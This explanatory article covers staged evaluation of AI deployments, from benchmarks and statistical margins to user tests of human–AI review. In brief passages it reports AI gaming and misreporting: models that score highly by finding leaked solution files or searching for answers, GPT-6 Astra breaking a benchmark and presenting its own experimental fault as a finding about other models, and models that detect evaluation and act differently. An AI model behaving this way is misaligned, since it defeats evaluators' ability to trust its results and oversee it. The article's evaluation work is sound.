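# Staged evaluation of AI deployments: benchmarks, user tests, sandbox pilots, phased rollouts and quality assurance

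## Why AI deployments are evaluated in stages

Staged evaluation means testing an AI system in steps, some before an organisation starts to use it and some long afterwards, and deciding after each step whether to go on. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer, and the company that supplies it is the vendor. A deployer may begin by running the system on a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule (a benchmark) and then watch intended users work with it. It may next try the system in an isolated technical environment (a sandbox), use it for a limited amount of real work (a pilot) and gradually widen that use (a phased rollout). For as long as the system runs, the deployer continues to check live outputs against a set standard (quality assurance).

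A deployer evaluates an AI system in stages because it has several questions, and evidence that answers one often doesn't answer the others. It needs to know whether the system does the task, whether the people who will work with it can use it, whether it works in the deployer's own office and on its own cases, whether it improves results, and whether it will keep working.

### Model, system and deployment

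Suppose a court wants software to transcribe its hearings. The model is the trained program that turns speech into text. The AI system includes the model and everything around it, such as the list of local names and legal terms, the screen on which a clerk corrects the draft, and the rule that a clerk must sign the result. The deployment is the use of that system by this court's clerks to produce the official record.

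Things can go wrong in any of the three. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, point out that speech recognition performs consistently worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and that such errors, once they enter an official transcript, can affect judicial outcomes. An error rate on test recordings describes the model. Whether a clerk catches the errors depends on the system, and the damage an uncaught error does depends on the deployment. (Raman and colleagues draw the lines a little differently. Their "system level" takes in the organisation's own decisions, and above it they place a society level for effects that build up across many institutions.)

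The court needs a different kind of evidence for each of its five questions. Tests on recordings with verified transcripts will show how often the system gets words wrong. To find out whether clerks notice the mistakes, someone has to watch them correct real drafts at their normal pace. A trial at the courthouse is needed to reveal problems caused by the courtroom's echo or the court's filing software. To learn whether it now gets better records sooner, the court must compare hearings with and without the system. It must also keep checking the system after these tests, because the vendor may have replaced the model by next spring.

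*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026), an article on how public law could govern AI testing, finds the same gap in medicine. A benchmark can show that a model scores well on diagnostic tasks without showing whether clinics that adopt it misdiagnose fewer patients. That also depends on how the tool fits into the clinic's routine and whether physicians follow its recommendations.

Different evaluation methods can give different results for the same application. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a pilot evaluation of seven applications with 19 field testers, 51 red teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults) and more than 1,500 expert annotations. Ho and colleagues report that the field testers rated one application's risk at 5.00 out of 10, while the expert annotators rated it at 3.58. For another application, the annotators gave the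 higher rating, 3.52 against the red teamers' 2.24. The size of these gaps means little with so few testers, but a deployer who had asked only one group would not have known that the other rated the risk differently.

### Baseline, control group, gate and drift

A score means little without a baseline, which is the performance a deployer compares the system with, usually that of the current way of doing the work. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, advises evaluators to plan for the baseline early, because AI projects move fast and can change the work before anyone has measured it. A baseline can be hard to find if the system does something nobody did before, or takes over a task so subjective that nobody kept figures on it. Ho and colleagues add that human decisions are also biased and error-prone, so existing practice is a fairer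 standard for a system than zero bias. That seems right, though a system can beat a poor baseline and still perform badly.

A baseline from last year has another weakness: other things may have changed since then. A control group, which is a set of people or cases handled without the system over the same period, removes this weakness. If people or cases are assigned at random, the groups should on average differ only in whether the system is used, so evaluators can attribute a difference in outcomes to the system.

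Colorado's Department of Labor and Employment tried out a generative AI assistant for fact-finding in benefits claims. Reviewers liked the assistant, and results were better than the historical figures, but comparison with a control group did not show the expected time savings. Ho and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the trial, conclude that user satisfaction is "necessary but insufficient" as a sign that a tool is worth buying. A department with only the satisfaction scores and the historical baseline would probably have bought the assistant for the wrong reason.

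A gate is the decision whether to move from one stage to the next, based on criteria written beforehand. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), a guide for organisations that build AI tools for low- and middle-income countries, describes a minimal gate before deployment. The team scores two or three qualities of the system, including at least one safety measure, on 30 to 50 test items, and agrees a pass mark for each quality with the product's owners. This is a low standard, because a fault that affects one answer in a hundred has about a 60 per cent chance of not appearing in a random set of 50.

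Writing down the pass mark before a test makes a bad result harder to explain away, but people can still set the mark low or move it later. US federal agencies have had to set and report performance goals since 1993, and Ho and colleagues recount that many learned to choose goals they were sure to meet. In 2023, the Social Security Administration aimed to process initial disability claims in 164 days on average. It took 218 days and set its 2025 target at 215.

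Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the users or the model that alters performance. In the court, it might come from a new type of case or a vendor's update. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives drift as one reason to keep measuring after launch. Another is that generative systems can produce different outputs from the same input, so an unchanged system may still do something that did not appear in any test. The NIST report also notes that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, so these models may behave differently in tests than in use.

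### Where the five-part list comes from

The sequence from benchmarks to quality assurance comes from part of one sentence in a recent proposal by Ho and colleagues, who want foundations to fund an independent body that would develop standards for evaluating AI. In describing that body's work, they list benchmarking, user-centred testing, sandbox pilots, phased rollouts and continuing quality assurance, "tailored to the risk profile and institutional context of each deployment". They do not define these items there or argue for their order. The phrase "sandbox pilots" also conflates sandboxes, which shield real cases from the system, with pilots, which usually do not.

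They call the proposed body an "MDRC for AI". The Ford Foundation and a group of US federal agencies founded MDRC in 1974 as the Manpower Demonstration Research Corporation, a nonprofit that would run a single project, Supported Work. Over five years, the $50 million project set up 15 organisations across the country to train and employ people with little or no work history, and tested whether this improved their lives. MDRC evaluated state welfare-to-work programmes in the 1980s and early 1990s, and later moved into education. It now has more than 300 staff and nearly 100 projects.

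What Ho and colleagues admire in MDRC is that it made a profession of evaluation, on the conviction that a new social programme needs careful testing just as a new drug does. The analogy strains at one point. A job-training scheme stays roughly the same for five years, and an AI product may go through many versions in that time. They see the difficulty, and propose a dedicated fund to pay for evaluation cycles much faster than those of conventional programme research. (Who should pay and who should test are questions about the institution around the deployment.)

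The same article contains a more careful comparison, of seven methods. Four of them are already common in AI: benchmarking, red-teaming, impact assessments (documents that set out a system's purpose, expected benefits, risks and data) and audits. The other three come from public administration. They are pilots and randomised trials, quality assurance, and performance measurement, which means regular reporting of indicators against goals. Reworded, the comparison looks like this:

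| Method | When it usually happens | Can it show cause and effect? | Time span | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Before launch | No | A snapshot | Separate parts, such as model outputs |
| Red-teaming | Before launch | No | A snapshot | Behaviour of the system |
| Impact assessment | Before development | No | An introductory period | Wider effects in the world |
| Audit | After launch | No | Long-term | Wider effects in the world |
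| Pilots and randomised trials | During a controlled introduction | Yes | An introductory period | Wider effects in the world |
| Quality assurance | After launch | No | Long-term | Behaviour of the system |
| Performance measurement | After launch | No | Long-term | Behaviour of the system |

Some entries need qualifying. The "yes" for pilots applies only to pilots with a control group, which Ho and colleagues require for any causal claim. A pilot in which everyone gets the tool should be marked "no". Audits are listed as long-term, although the article elsewhere calls them episodic. Quality assurance could yield causal evidence if reviewers also checked a random set of cases that staff had handled without AI.

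Even so, no row combines causal evidence with a long time span. A trial can show that a system made a difference during the months the trial ran, and quality assurance can show that outputs still meet the standard two years later, but a deployer who wants to know both has to do both. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend mixing the methods, with the more demanding ones for deployments that could do more harm, an idea that leads to risk tiers.

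### Two other schemes

The playbook grew out of a proposal by Abrol, Chia and colleagues, *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, then convened 30 experts from computer science, economics and related fields to agree on practices. The playbook has four levels. Model evaluation (Level 1) tests whether the AI system performs as intended. Product evaluation (Level 2) tests whether people adopt the product and keep using it. User evaluation (Level 3) tests whether the product changes what they think, feel and do. Impact evaluation (Level 4) tests whether it improves an outcome such as learning, health or income, compared with what would have happened without it.

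The argument for this order is that success at each level is necessary for success at the next. People will not keep using a tool that gives bad answers, and a tool that nobody uses will not raise anyone's income. The early levels are also quicker and cheaper to evaluate, so Abrol and colleagues advise funders against asking for an impact study too soon. However, success at an early level does not guarantee success later. A student can spend hours with a tutoring app and learn nothing, and according to the Center for Global Development, no single measure from the early levels reliably predicts long-term outcomes.

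FarmerChat, an advice service from the organisation Digital Green that has reached about 1.6 million farmers in six countries, shows how different the evidence is from level to level. In the Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, Tim Ohlenburg and Digital Green's chief executive Rikin Gandhi go through it:

- At Level 1, extra training of the model raised average recall on a crop-advice benchmark (roughly, the share of the correct material that its answers contained) from 0.26 to above 0.5, with less progress on some crops than on others.
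- At Level 2, a shorter registration raised completed sign-ups by 21 per cent. Users of visual stories had longer sessions, which might mean interest or confusion.
- At Level 3, about seven in ten users in a Kenyan survey said they had acted on the advice.
- At Level 4, randomised trials are under way.

So the service reached its present size before anyone knew whether it improves harvests or incomes. Ohlenburg and Gandhi acknowledge this, and they think the survey helped to justify the cost of a trial but cannot replace one.

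*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) sets out a framework named after its six stages and illustrates it with a chatbot for schools. Evaluators first ask teachers, school leaders and communities what matters to them, and hear a concern that staff and pupils will defer to the chatbot (Contextualize). They turn "over-reliance" into something observable, such as how often a teacher reviews AI-written quizzes, and plan how to collect the evidence (Identify). They run the test with teachers from different schools and with different experience (Represent), analyse transcripts and quiz results against the original concern (Compare), and discuss the findings with the people who have to act on them (Learn). They then monitor the chatbot in the classroom and across the district (Extend). Each stage produces a document that the next stage starts from.

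The framework is meant to measure effects that build up over time. A chatbot's answer is a primary effect, a change in a teacher's habits is a secondary one, and a shift in what pupils learn over the years is a tertiary one. Benchmarks measure only primary effects. Schwartz and colleagues admit that their approach is slower and more expensive than automated testing, and that many teams could not sustain it alone. They argue plausibly that the framework would make measurements more valid, but the school example is hypothetical and they offer no results from a deployment.

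Under all three schemes, a benchmark score is not enough to justify deployment, and evaluation continues after launch. The schemes divide the work differently, however. The five-part list is broadly ordered by exposure, as the system moves closer to real cases and then handles more of them. The playbook's levels are ordered by effect, from the system's output to users' habits to outcomes such as a harvest. CIRCLE follows the steps of a single evaluation, and its evaluators could choose any method on the five-part list at the planning stage.

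They also differ over causation. Ho and colleagues and the Center for Global Development treat a comparison with people who lack the tool as the decisive evidence about benefit. Schwartz and colleagues treat comparison groups as one design option among several and put more weight on asking the right people what to measure. A deployer can combine the two approaches, since a trial with an excellent control group is wasted if it measures something nobody on site cares about, and a carefully chosen measure cannot by itself show that the system caused the change.

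### When a system goes back a stage

In all of these sequences, a team may have to return to an earlier stage. According to *About this playbook*, the introduction to the playbook's online version, results at one level may require a team to revisit the level before. If the FarmerChat trials find no gain in income, the advice may have been wrong, in which case the team would return to the benchmark. Farmers may have stopped opening the app, in which case the team would return to work on the product. Or they may have read the advice but been unable to afford the fertiliser, which further work on the model would not fix.

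A change in the system can also require repeating earlier stages, even when nothing has failed. The UK *Guidance* describes a cycle of development, small-scale testing, pilot and full roll-out, with an evaluation after each interim stage to inform the decision on the next. It recommends repeating the final evaluation if the system or its context has changed substantially. For trials, the Center for Global Development recommends using a single frozen version of the product, or a small number of labelled versions, so that everyone knows which version the results apply to. The drawback is that the vendor may be selling a different version by the time the data are in.

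Which stages a deployer has to repeat depends on what has changed. After a change to the prompt or model version, the deployer can rerun the fixed benchmark tasks in an afternoon if they are automated, and a marked difference in the scores is a reason to repeat the user tests. A new group of users doesn't change the benchmark scores, but the results of the user tests and the pilot may no longer apply.

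## Benchmarks: scoring the system on fixed tasks

A benchmark is usually the cheapest test a deployer can run, because it needs no users or live cases. Vendors publish benchmark scores for their models, but deployers don't choose the tasks, so a deployer with a lot at stake has reason to build its own small benchmark.

Two recent guides cover the method. NIST issued the initial public draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) in January 2026. It listed deployers among the main readers in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* in July 2026, building on the NIST draft. The network's guide is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks and doesn't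 cover building new ones, but most of its advice also applies to a home-made test.

### Building a benchmark for one deployment

The court that wants transcription software, for example, could test the claim that, in hearings at this courthouse, at least 90 per cent of one-minute passages need no correction that would change their meaning. "The system transcribes accurately" would be too vague to test. The more specific claim still doesn't cover some things, such as whether clerks catch the remaining errors, and the network advises evaluators to write down such exclusions. It also advises them to measure the parts of a skill separately. A system might transcribe ordinary speech well and the names of drugs badly, and a single average score wouldn't show the difference.

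Next the court should draw test passages at random from recent hearings, because the easiest ones to find may all be clear recordings, or all notorious ones. Random selection works poorly for rare cases. If one hearing in twenty uses an interpreter, a sample of 200 passages will contain about ten from such hearings, too few to tell a good system from a mediocre one. The court can add more of these passages, report their score separately, and weight them in the overall score by how common they are in actual hearings. It should also score the clerks' existing transcripts of the same passages as a baseline.

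The scoring rule has to match the claim. Speech recognition has a standard measure, the word error rate, which a computer can calculate in seconds, but it treats a lost "not" the same as a lost "the". The network warns that automating the scoring pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. Here, someone who knows the law has to judge whether an error changes the meaning. A second person should mark some of the same passages independently, to find out whether the rule is clear. (A language model can do the marking if people check a sample of its marks.)

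Then the court holds constant everything that could change the output, including the model version, the company that runs it, the prompt, the list of local names, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. According to the network, outputs vary even at temperature zero, and two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. When the court compares two vendors, it must score both systems the same way, but it can give them different prompts, since a prompt that suits one model may suit the other badly.

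Staff will want to improve the prompt once they see the first mistakes. If they tune it on the passages that also produce the final score, the score will overstate the system's performance. The network therefore recommends three separate sets: two to five cases for a first look, 70 to 80 per cent of the cases for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent that nobody looks at until the final run. It calls the percentages a rule of thumb. In a small benchmark of 200 passages, they would leave only 40 to 60 for the final score, which roughly doubles the margin of error. A court that wants 200 cases in its final test should collect the tuning cases on top of those. All passages from one hearing should go in the same set, or the team will tune the system to voices that come up again in the final test.

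The court should start with a small run to catch faults in the test itself, then run every case several times, keep full logs and read the failures. It should also read some of the successes, because models can score highly without doing the task. The network's examples include searching for the answers online and finding solution files left in the test environment. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves), adds that each measure should have its own pass mark and that evaluators should not merge the measures into one score. A high success rate then cannot make up for forbidden actions.

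### The margin of error

Suppose the system gets 180 of 200 passages right, or 90 per cent. Another 200 passages would have given a slightly different figure. If the passages come from 200 different hearings, so that the result on one tells the court nothing about the result on another, the standard error of the score is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which is about 4 points, so it runs from 86 to 94 per cent. The court's pass mark of 90 lies right in the middle, and the test has not settled whether the system meets the claim. A gate that asks only for a score of at least 90 would let through a system with a true accuracy of 88 per cent more than one time in five.

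Now suppose the 200 passages come from only ten hearings, 20 from each. Passages from one hearing share speakers, microphones and echo, so they tend to go right or wrong together. Say the correlation between two passages from the same hearing is 0.2. Survey statisticians correct for this with a factor they call the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, carries over to benchmarks. With ρ for the correlation and n for the size of each group, the variance of the score grows by

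1 + ρ(n − 1) = 1 + 0.2 × 19 = 4.8.

The standard error grows by a factor of about 2.2, the square root of 4.8, and the interval widens to about 9 points either way, from 81 to 99 per cent. The 200 passages carry only as much information as 42 independent ones. Even thousands more passages from the same ten hearings would leave the margin above 8 points, whereas a few dozen more hearings would reduce it much further.

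Even the 9-point margin is optimistic. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for the standard correction, which tends to understate the uncertainty when there are fewer. A textbook adjustment for having only ten groups widens the margin to 10.5 points. This puts the top of the interval above 100 per cent, a sign that the formula is unreliable here. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) shows that intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which underlies the 1.96 rule, fail when a test is small or its questions come in groups.

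Detecting a small difference between two systems takes many cases. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library that calculates the number needed, using a standard formula for two proportions. By that formula, a court that wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 85 and 90 per cent accuracy needs nearly 700 independent cases for each system. With 200 for each, it can expect to detect only a gap of about ten points. Running both systems on the same passages usually lowers the number needed, because both tend to make mistakes on the same passages.

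### These cases or all cases like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of test items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. The estimate may be the same for both, but the uncertainty differs. If the court wants to know only how the system does on these 200 passages, the only uncertainty is whether the system would produce the same outputs again. If it wants to know about next year's hearings, it also has to allow for chance in which passages were sampled.

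An invented example makes the difference visible. Let the system be right every time on 160 of the passages and right half the time on the other 40, which gives a true accuracy of 90 per cent on the set. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) models a benchmark in just this way, with a separate probability of success, p, for each item. With n items and k runs of each, the variance of the average score is

[variance of p + (average of p(1 − p)) / k] / n.

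In the example the variance of p is 0.04 and the average of p(1 − p) is 0.05. For benchmark accuracy the variance of p drops out, because the items are fixed. The 95 per cent margins are then as follows:

| Runs of each passage | Margin for these 200 passages | Margin for all passages of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 points | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 1.0 point | 2.9 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.8 points |

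Repeated runs can remove all the uncertainty about how the system performs on these passages, but only about a third of the uncertainty about how it will perform on next year's. To reduce the rest, the court has to collect more passages.

Deployers nearly always care about performance on the wider class of tasks, but a leaderboard can easily establish only performance on the benchmark's own questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Such a result shows that one model is better at those questions, but not that it is better at science. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and recommend a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each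 question along with the ability of each system. This method gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions. No such method extends the result to cases unlike the sample, such as hearings in a new courtroom with different microphones.

### Average accuracy and reliability

A system that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has about a 43 per cent chance of succeeding on eight unrelated tasks in a row (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43), however its failures are distributed across tasks. If it attempts the same task eight times, the distribution matters a great deal. A system with a 90 per cent chance of success on every task will complete only about 43 per cent of the tasks on all eight attempts. A system that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth will complete 90 per cent of them on all eight attempts, although its average accuracy is the same.

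The system with the fixed failures is easier to use because the court can find out which passages it gets wrong (perhaps those with two people talking at once) and give them to a clerk from the start. With the other system, any passage might fail. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) raises this point and asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement of benchmark testing. NIST's draft treats them mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

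*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but an overall measure of reliability improved only slightly. Current models are much stronger, so the finding may not hold for them. The study still shows that deployers can't infer reliability from accuracy and have to measure it.

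*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures reliability by sorting tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on analytical work in several stages. On 48 tasks of one type, the model GLM-5.3-Flash was right on all three attempts for 15 tasks, on one or two attempts for 11 and on none for 22. It therefore scores 31 per cent if every attempt must be right and 54 per cent if one is enough. A vendor could truthfully advertise either figure, so a buyer needs to ask how many attempts the score allows and how many must be right.

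How reliable a system must be depends on who acts on its output. The Princeton researchers suggest that an agent with 90 per cent accuracy may be good enough to help a person but not to work alone. The court's system would not be reliable enough on its own, so the case for using it depends partly on the clerk's signature.

### Contamination and hidden test data

A benchmark score can overstate a model's ability because the questions or answers were in its training data, a problem evaluators call contamination. Deployers can seldom rule this out for a public benchmark because they can't search the vendor's training data. Training on questions in a benchmark's format also raises scores.

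A high score can result from other faults, which cannot be told apart by the score alone. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, began to review public benchmarks in October 2026, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had found a creative way to break one of Epoch's own benchmarks, based on a board game. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the same publication that Epoch had reviewed more benchmarks. It had verified one and found three flawed, and four others did not provide enough information for a verdict. Eight benchmarks is a small sample, and Epoch may not have picked them at random, but a deployer should at least look at the test items before relying on a published score.

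NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme guards against contamination by running models on blind data in a closed environment, so that developers can't train on the questions (NIST, 2026). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that developers volunteer their models, while researchers and other experts can contribute a dataset and a task. NIST then tests leading models on that task and gives the contributors the comparison. The programme opened in July 2026 with models that interpret images and video in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases.

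Blind data removes one reason to distrust a score, but a genomics task still doesn't resemble a court hearing. NIST itself cautions against assuming that early results will predict performance across all real-world applications.

A benchmark built from local cases offers the same protection and a closer match to the work. The court's recordings were never on the public web, and the court can keep the verified transcripts on its own machines. But every test run may send the recordings to the vendor's servers, so the contract has to forbid the vendor from training on them. For organisations that want a fuller procedure, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announces a draft four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own goals. The method covers more than benchmarks. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation".

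### Saturation and the choice between systems

Public benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best systems all score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer tell them apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a test in advanced mathematics, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar games. At scores this high, neither test can show whether a rival is slightly better or slightly worse. By the formula above, distinguishing a system with 99 per cent accuracy from one with 98 per cent takes about 2,300 cases for each system.

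A score near the maximum on a local benchmark is good news, provided that the tasks are the ones the deployer needs done and the pass mark is the standard it applies to its staff. For example, Hong, Burnham and Bye removed a basic chart-making task from their tests because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

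### When benchmarks and real work disagree

The remaining weakness is poor construct validity, which means a test doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure. Medical licensing exams are a standard example. Language models do well on them, but when Hager and colleagues (2024) gave models real patients' records, performance fell by up to 15 per cent.

Epoch combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that this number hides differences between kinds of task. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on the software benchmarks alone GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A firm that wanted a programming assistant and looked only at the overall index would have preferred the model with the lower software score.

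Epoch then tested models on its own work. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results against the standards it applies to employees. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues treat that as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

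A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the index, but on Epoch's own tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre.

The gap is large enough to matter to a buyer, and it did not show in the index. But it is a gap between averages over a small number of hand-graded tasks. In a set of 11, like the one Epoch used in October, a 55-point lead on a single task moves the difference between the averages by 5 points. Epoch's tasks are also not a court's own, so a court has no more reason to expect Fable 5.2 to lead by 17 points on its transcripts than to expect a tie, and it has good reason to run both models on them.

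### Listing a benchmark's assumptions

A local benchmark doesn't remove the problem, because it also rests on assumptions about how people will use the system. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) propose that makers of health benchmarks list these assumptions so that others can test them one by one. They group the assumptions by the evidence needed to test them. Task assumptions concern whether the test conversations resemble real ones, which evaluators can check with a sample of real conversations. Outcome assumptions concern whether the score reflects what happens afterwards, such as what a patient decides to do, and evaluators can't check these from conversations alone.

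They show the use of this with a trial by Bean and colleagues (2026), in which members of the public consulted language models about medical scenarios. Given a complete case in one message written by doctors, the models identified the right condition 95 per cent of the time. People who used them identified it 34 per cent of the time. Raman and colleagues drop the assumptions in turn:

- With messages written by patients in place of the doctors' versions, accuracy falls from 95 to 83 per cent.
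- With a conversation of several turns in place of a single message, it falls to 64 per cent.
- The last 30 points, down to 34 per cent, they attribute to outcome assumptions, chiefly that the model's answer becomes the person's decision.

A more realistic benchmark could therefore have revealed about half the gap before anyone ran a trial. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the two assumptions in the other order would change the 12 and 19 points, though not their sum of 31, and that the figures may not apply to other studies.

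To make the listing routine, they suggest a form called a BenchmarkCard. The benchmark's makers fill in one part once, with facts about its design. Each deployer then adds whether those facts hold in its own setting. For the medical benchmark, the card looks roughly like this:

| Question | The benchmark | Does it hold when patients use the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the cases? | Experienced physicians | No, patients write their own messages |
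| Does each case contain all the information needed? | Yes | Partly, since patients leave things out or get them wrong |
| Is there one message or a conversation? | One message | No, there is a conversation |
| Does the model's answer count as the decision? | Yes | No, the patient decides |
| What does the score measure? | How often the model chooses correctly | No, the result depends on what the patient does |

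Each "no" answer identifies something to test. The proposed check for task assumptions is a statistical test of whether benchmark conversations and real ones come from the same distribution. This seems the wrong test, because two sets of conversations never match exactly. With enough data, it will nearly always find a difference, even one that doesn't affect the score. The stepwise calculation is more useful because it measures by how many points each assumption changes the score.

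A card for the court's benchmark would have good answers in the upper rows, because the passages come from the court's own hearings and microphones. The row about decisions would still read "no", because the benchmark scores the system's draft rather than the official record, which is the version the clerk signs.

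## User-centred tests: how people perform with the system

A user-centred test measures what people achieve when they work with an AI system. Intended users do realistic tasks with it, and evaluators score the finished work. At the court, the finished work is the transcript that a clerk signs. Each case takes up a user's working time, so these tests usually cover far fewer cases than a benchmark does.

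### Running the test

The court first has to recruit clerks like those who will use the software. If it only takes volunteers, it will probably get people who enjoy new software, so it should also include some who are slow, sceptical or new to the job. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, use the term "user entropy" for the variety in how people phrase requests, adapt their work and interpret outputs. They want evaluators to measure this variety rather than treat it as noise. The court should therefore report each clerk's result as well as the average. If ten clerks sign accurate transcripts and two sign poor ones, the software may be fine and those two may need training.

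The tasks should be recordings of closed cases for which the court has verified transcripts. Clerks should work at their normal pace, with the usual interruptions, because someone who has all afternoon for a ten-minute hearing will catch errors that a busy clerk would miss. Each clerk does a randomly assigned half of the hearings with the system and the other half without it, and never gets the same hearing twice. This gives the court a baseline from the same people in the same week.

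For each hearing, the evaluators record whether the signed transcript meets the standard, how long the clerk took from opening the recording to signing the transcript, and which of the system's errors the clerk caught or accepted. Schwartz and Waters point out that even a correct output may need so much checking or rework that it creates a burden instead of the expected saving.

Interviews come last, and they work best when the tester and interviewer can refer to the log. Schwartz and colleagues pair testers' accounts with transcripts of what they did. A clerk who is shown a missed error may say that the sentence sounded right, or that the software made it tedious to replay the audio. The vendor can fix the second problem. Interviews are much weaker evidence of how well people performed, because clerks don't know about the errors they missed.

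### Usability, reliance and satisfaction

The test measures three qualities that are easy to confuse:

| Quality | Question | Measures at the court |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | Can people do the task with the system? | Share of transcripts finished to standard, time taken, mistakes in operating the software |
| Reliance | Do people accept the right outputs and reject the wrong ones? | Share of wrong passages that clerks leave in, share of right passages that they change |
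| Satisfaction | Do people like working with it? | Questionnaire ratings, comments in interviews |

A system can score high on one measure and low on another. If a single keystroke accepts a whole page, the software is quick and pleasant to use, but clerks may accept pages they haven't read. Satisfaction is also weak evidence of results, as Colorado's benefits department found when reviewers liked an assistant that brought none of the expected time savings.

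Over-reliance means accepting outputs that are wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting outputs that are right. Asking people how much they trust the system doesn't measure either, because complete trust does no harm when the system is right. Evaluators need to know which outputs were wrong and what people did with each output.

The usual way to find out is to plant known errors. The court can take them from its benchmark runs, which already contain the system's real mistakes, such as a missing "not" or one drug name in place of another. Invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Planted errors should also be about as common as real ones, because clerks who find a mistake in every other passage will start to look for them. The court should tell the clerks that some drafts may contain planted errors, but not which drafts. It should keep all of these drafts away from the official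 record.

At a realistic error rate, the test yields few errors per person. Suppose 15 clerks each check 40 passages, four of them wrong, and together they catch 36 of the 60 errors, or 60 per cent. The 95 per cent margin is about 12 points either way, or about 16 if each clerk's results on different errors have a correlation of 0.2. A test this size can show that clerks miss many errors, but it is too small to compare two versions of the editing screen. As with passages from the same hearing, adding clerks narrows the margin more than giving each clerk more passages.

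One round of testing also can't show how habits change. The court could repeat its test with new errors after six months. If the same clerks catch 60 per cent of the errors in the first week and 35 per cent six months later, they have probably stopped reading closely.

### The person, the system and the two together

A full test compares the person alone, the system alone and the person with the system. The pair will do better than either alone only if the person corrects the system's mistakes and leaves its correct work unchanged.

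Suppose a court transcription system gets 90 of 100 passages right, and a clerk typing from scratch gets 85 right. When editing the system's draft, the clerk corrects three of the ten wrong passages but introduces errors into six of the right ones, perhaps by changing an unfamiliar drug name to a familiar one. The signed transcript has 90 + 3 − 6 = 87 passages right. In another court, the system gets 80 right and the clerk alone gets 95. This clerk corrects 12 of the system's 20 errors but introduces an error into one right passage, so the signed transcript has 80 + 12 − 1 = 91 passages right.

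| | System alone | Clerk alone | Clerk with system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court with the better system | 90 | 85 | 87 |
| Court with the better clerk | 80 | 95 | 91 |

In both courts the pair does worse than the better of the two alone. Let a be the system's accuracy, c the share of wrong outputs that the person corrects and s the share of right outputs that the person spoils. The accuracy of the pair is then

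a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c,

and this is higher than a only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a). When the system is right 90 per cent of the time, the person must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one. At 99 per cent the ratio is 99. Human review of a very accurate system can therefore lower its accuracy unless reviewers hardly ever spoil anything.

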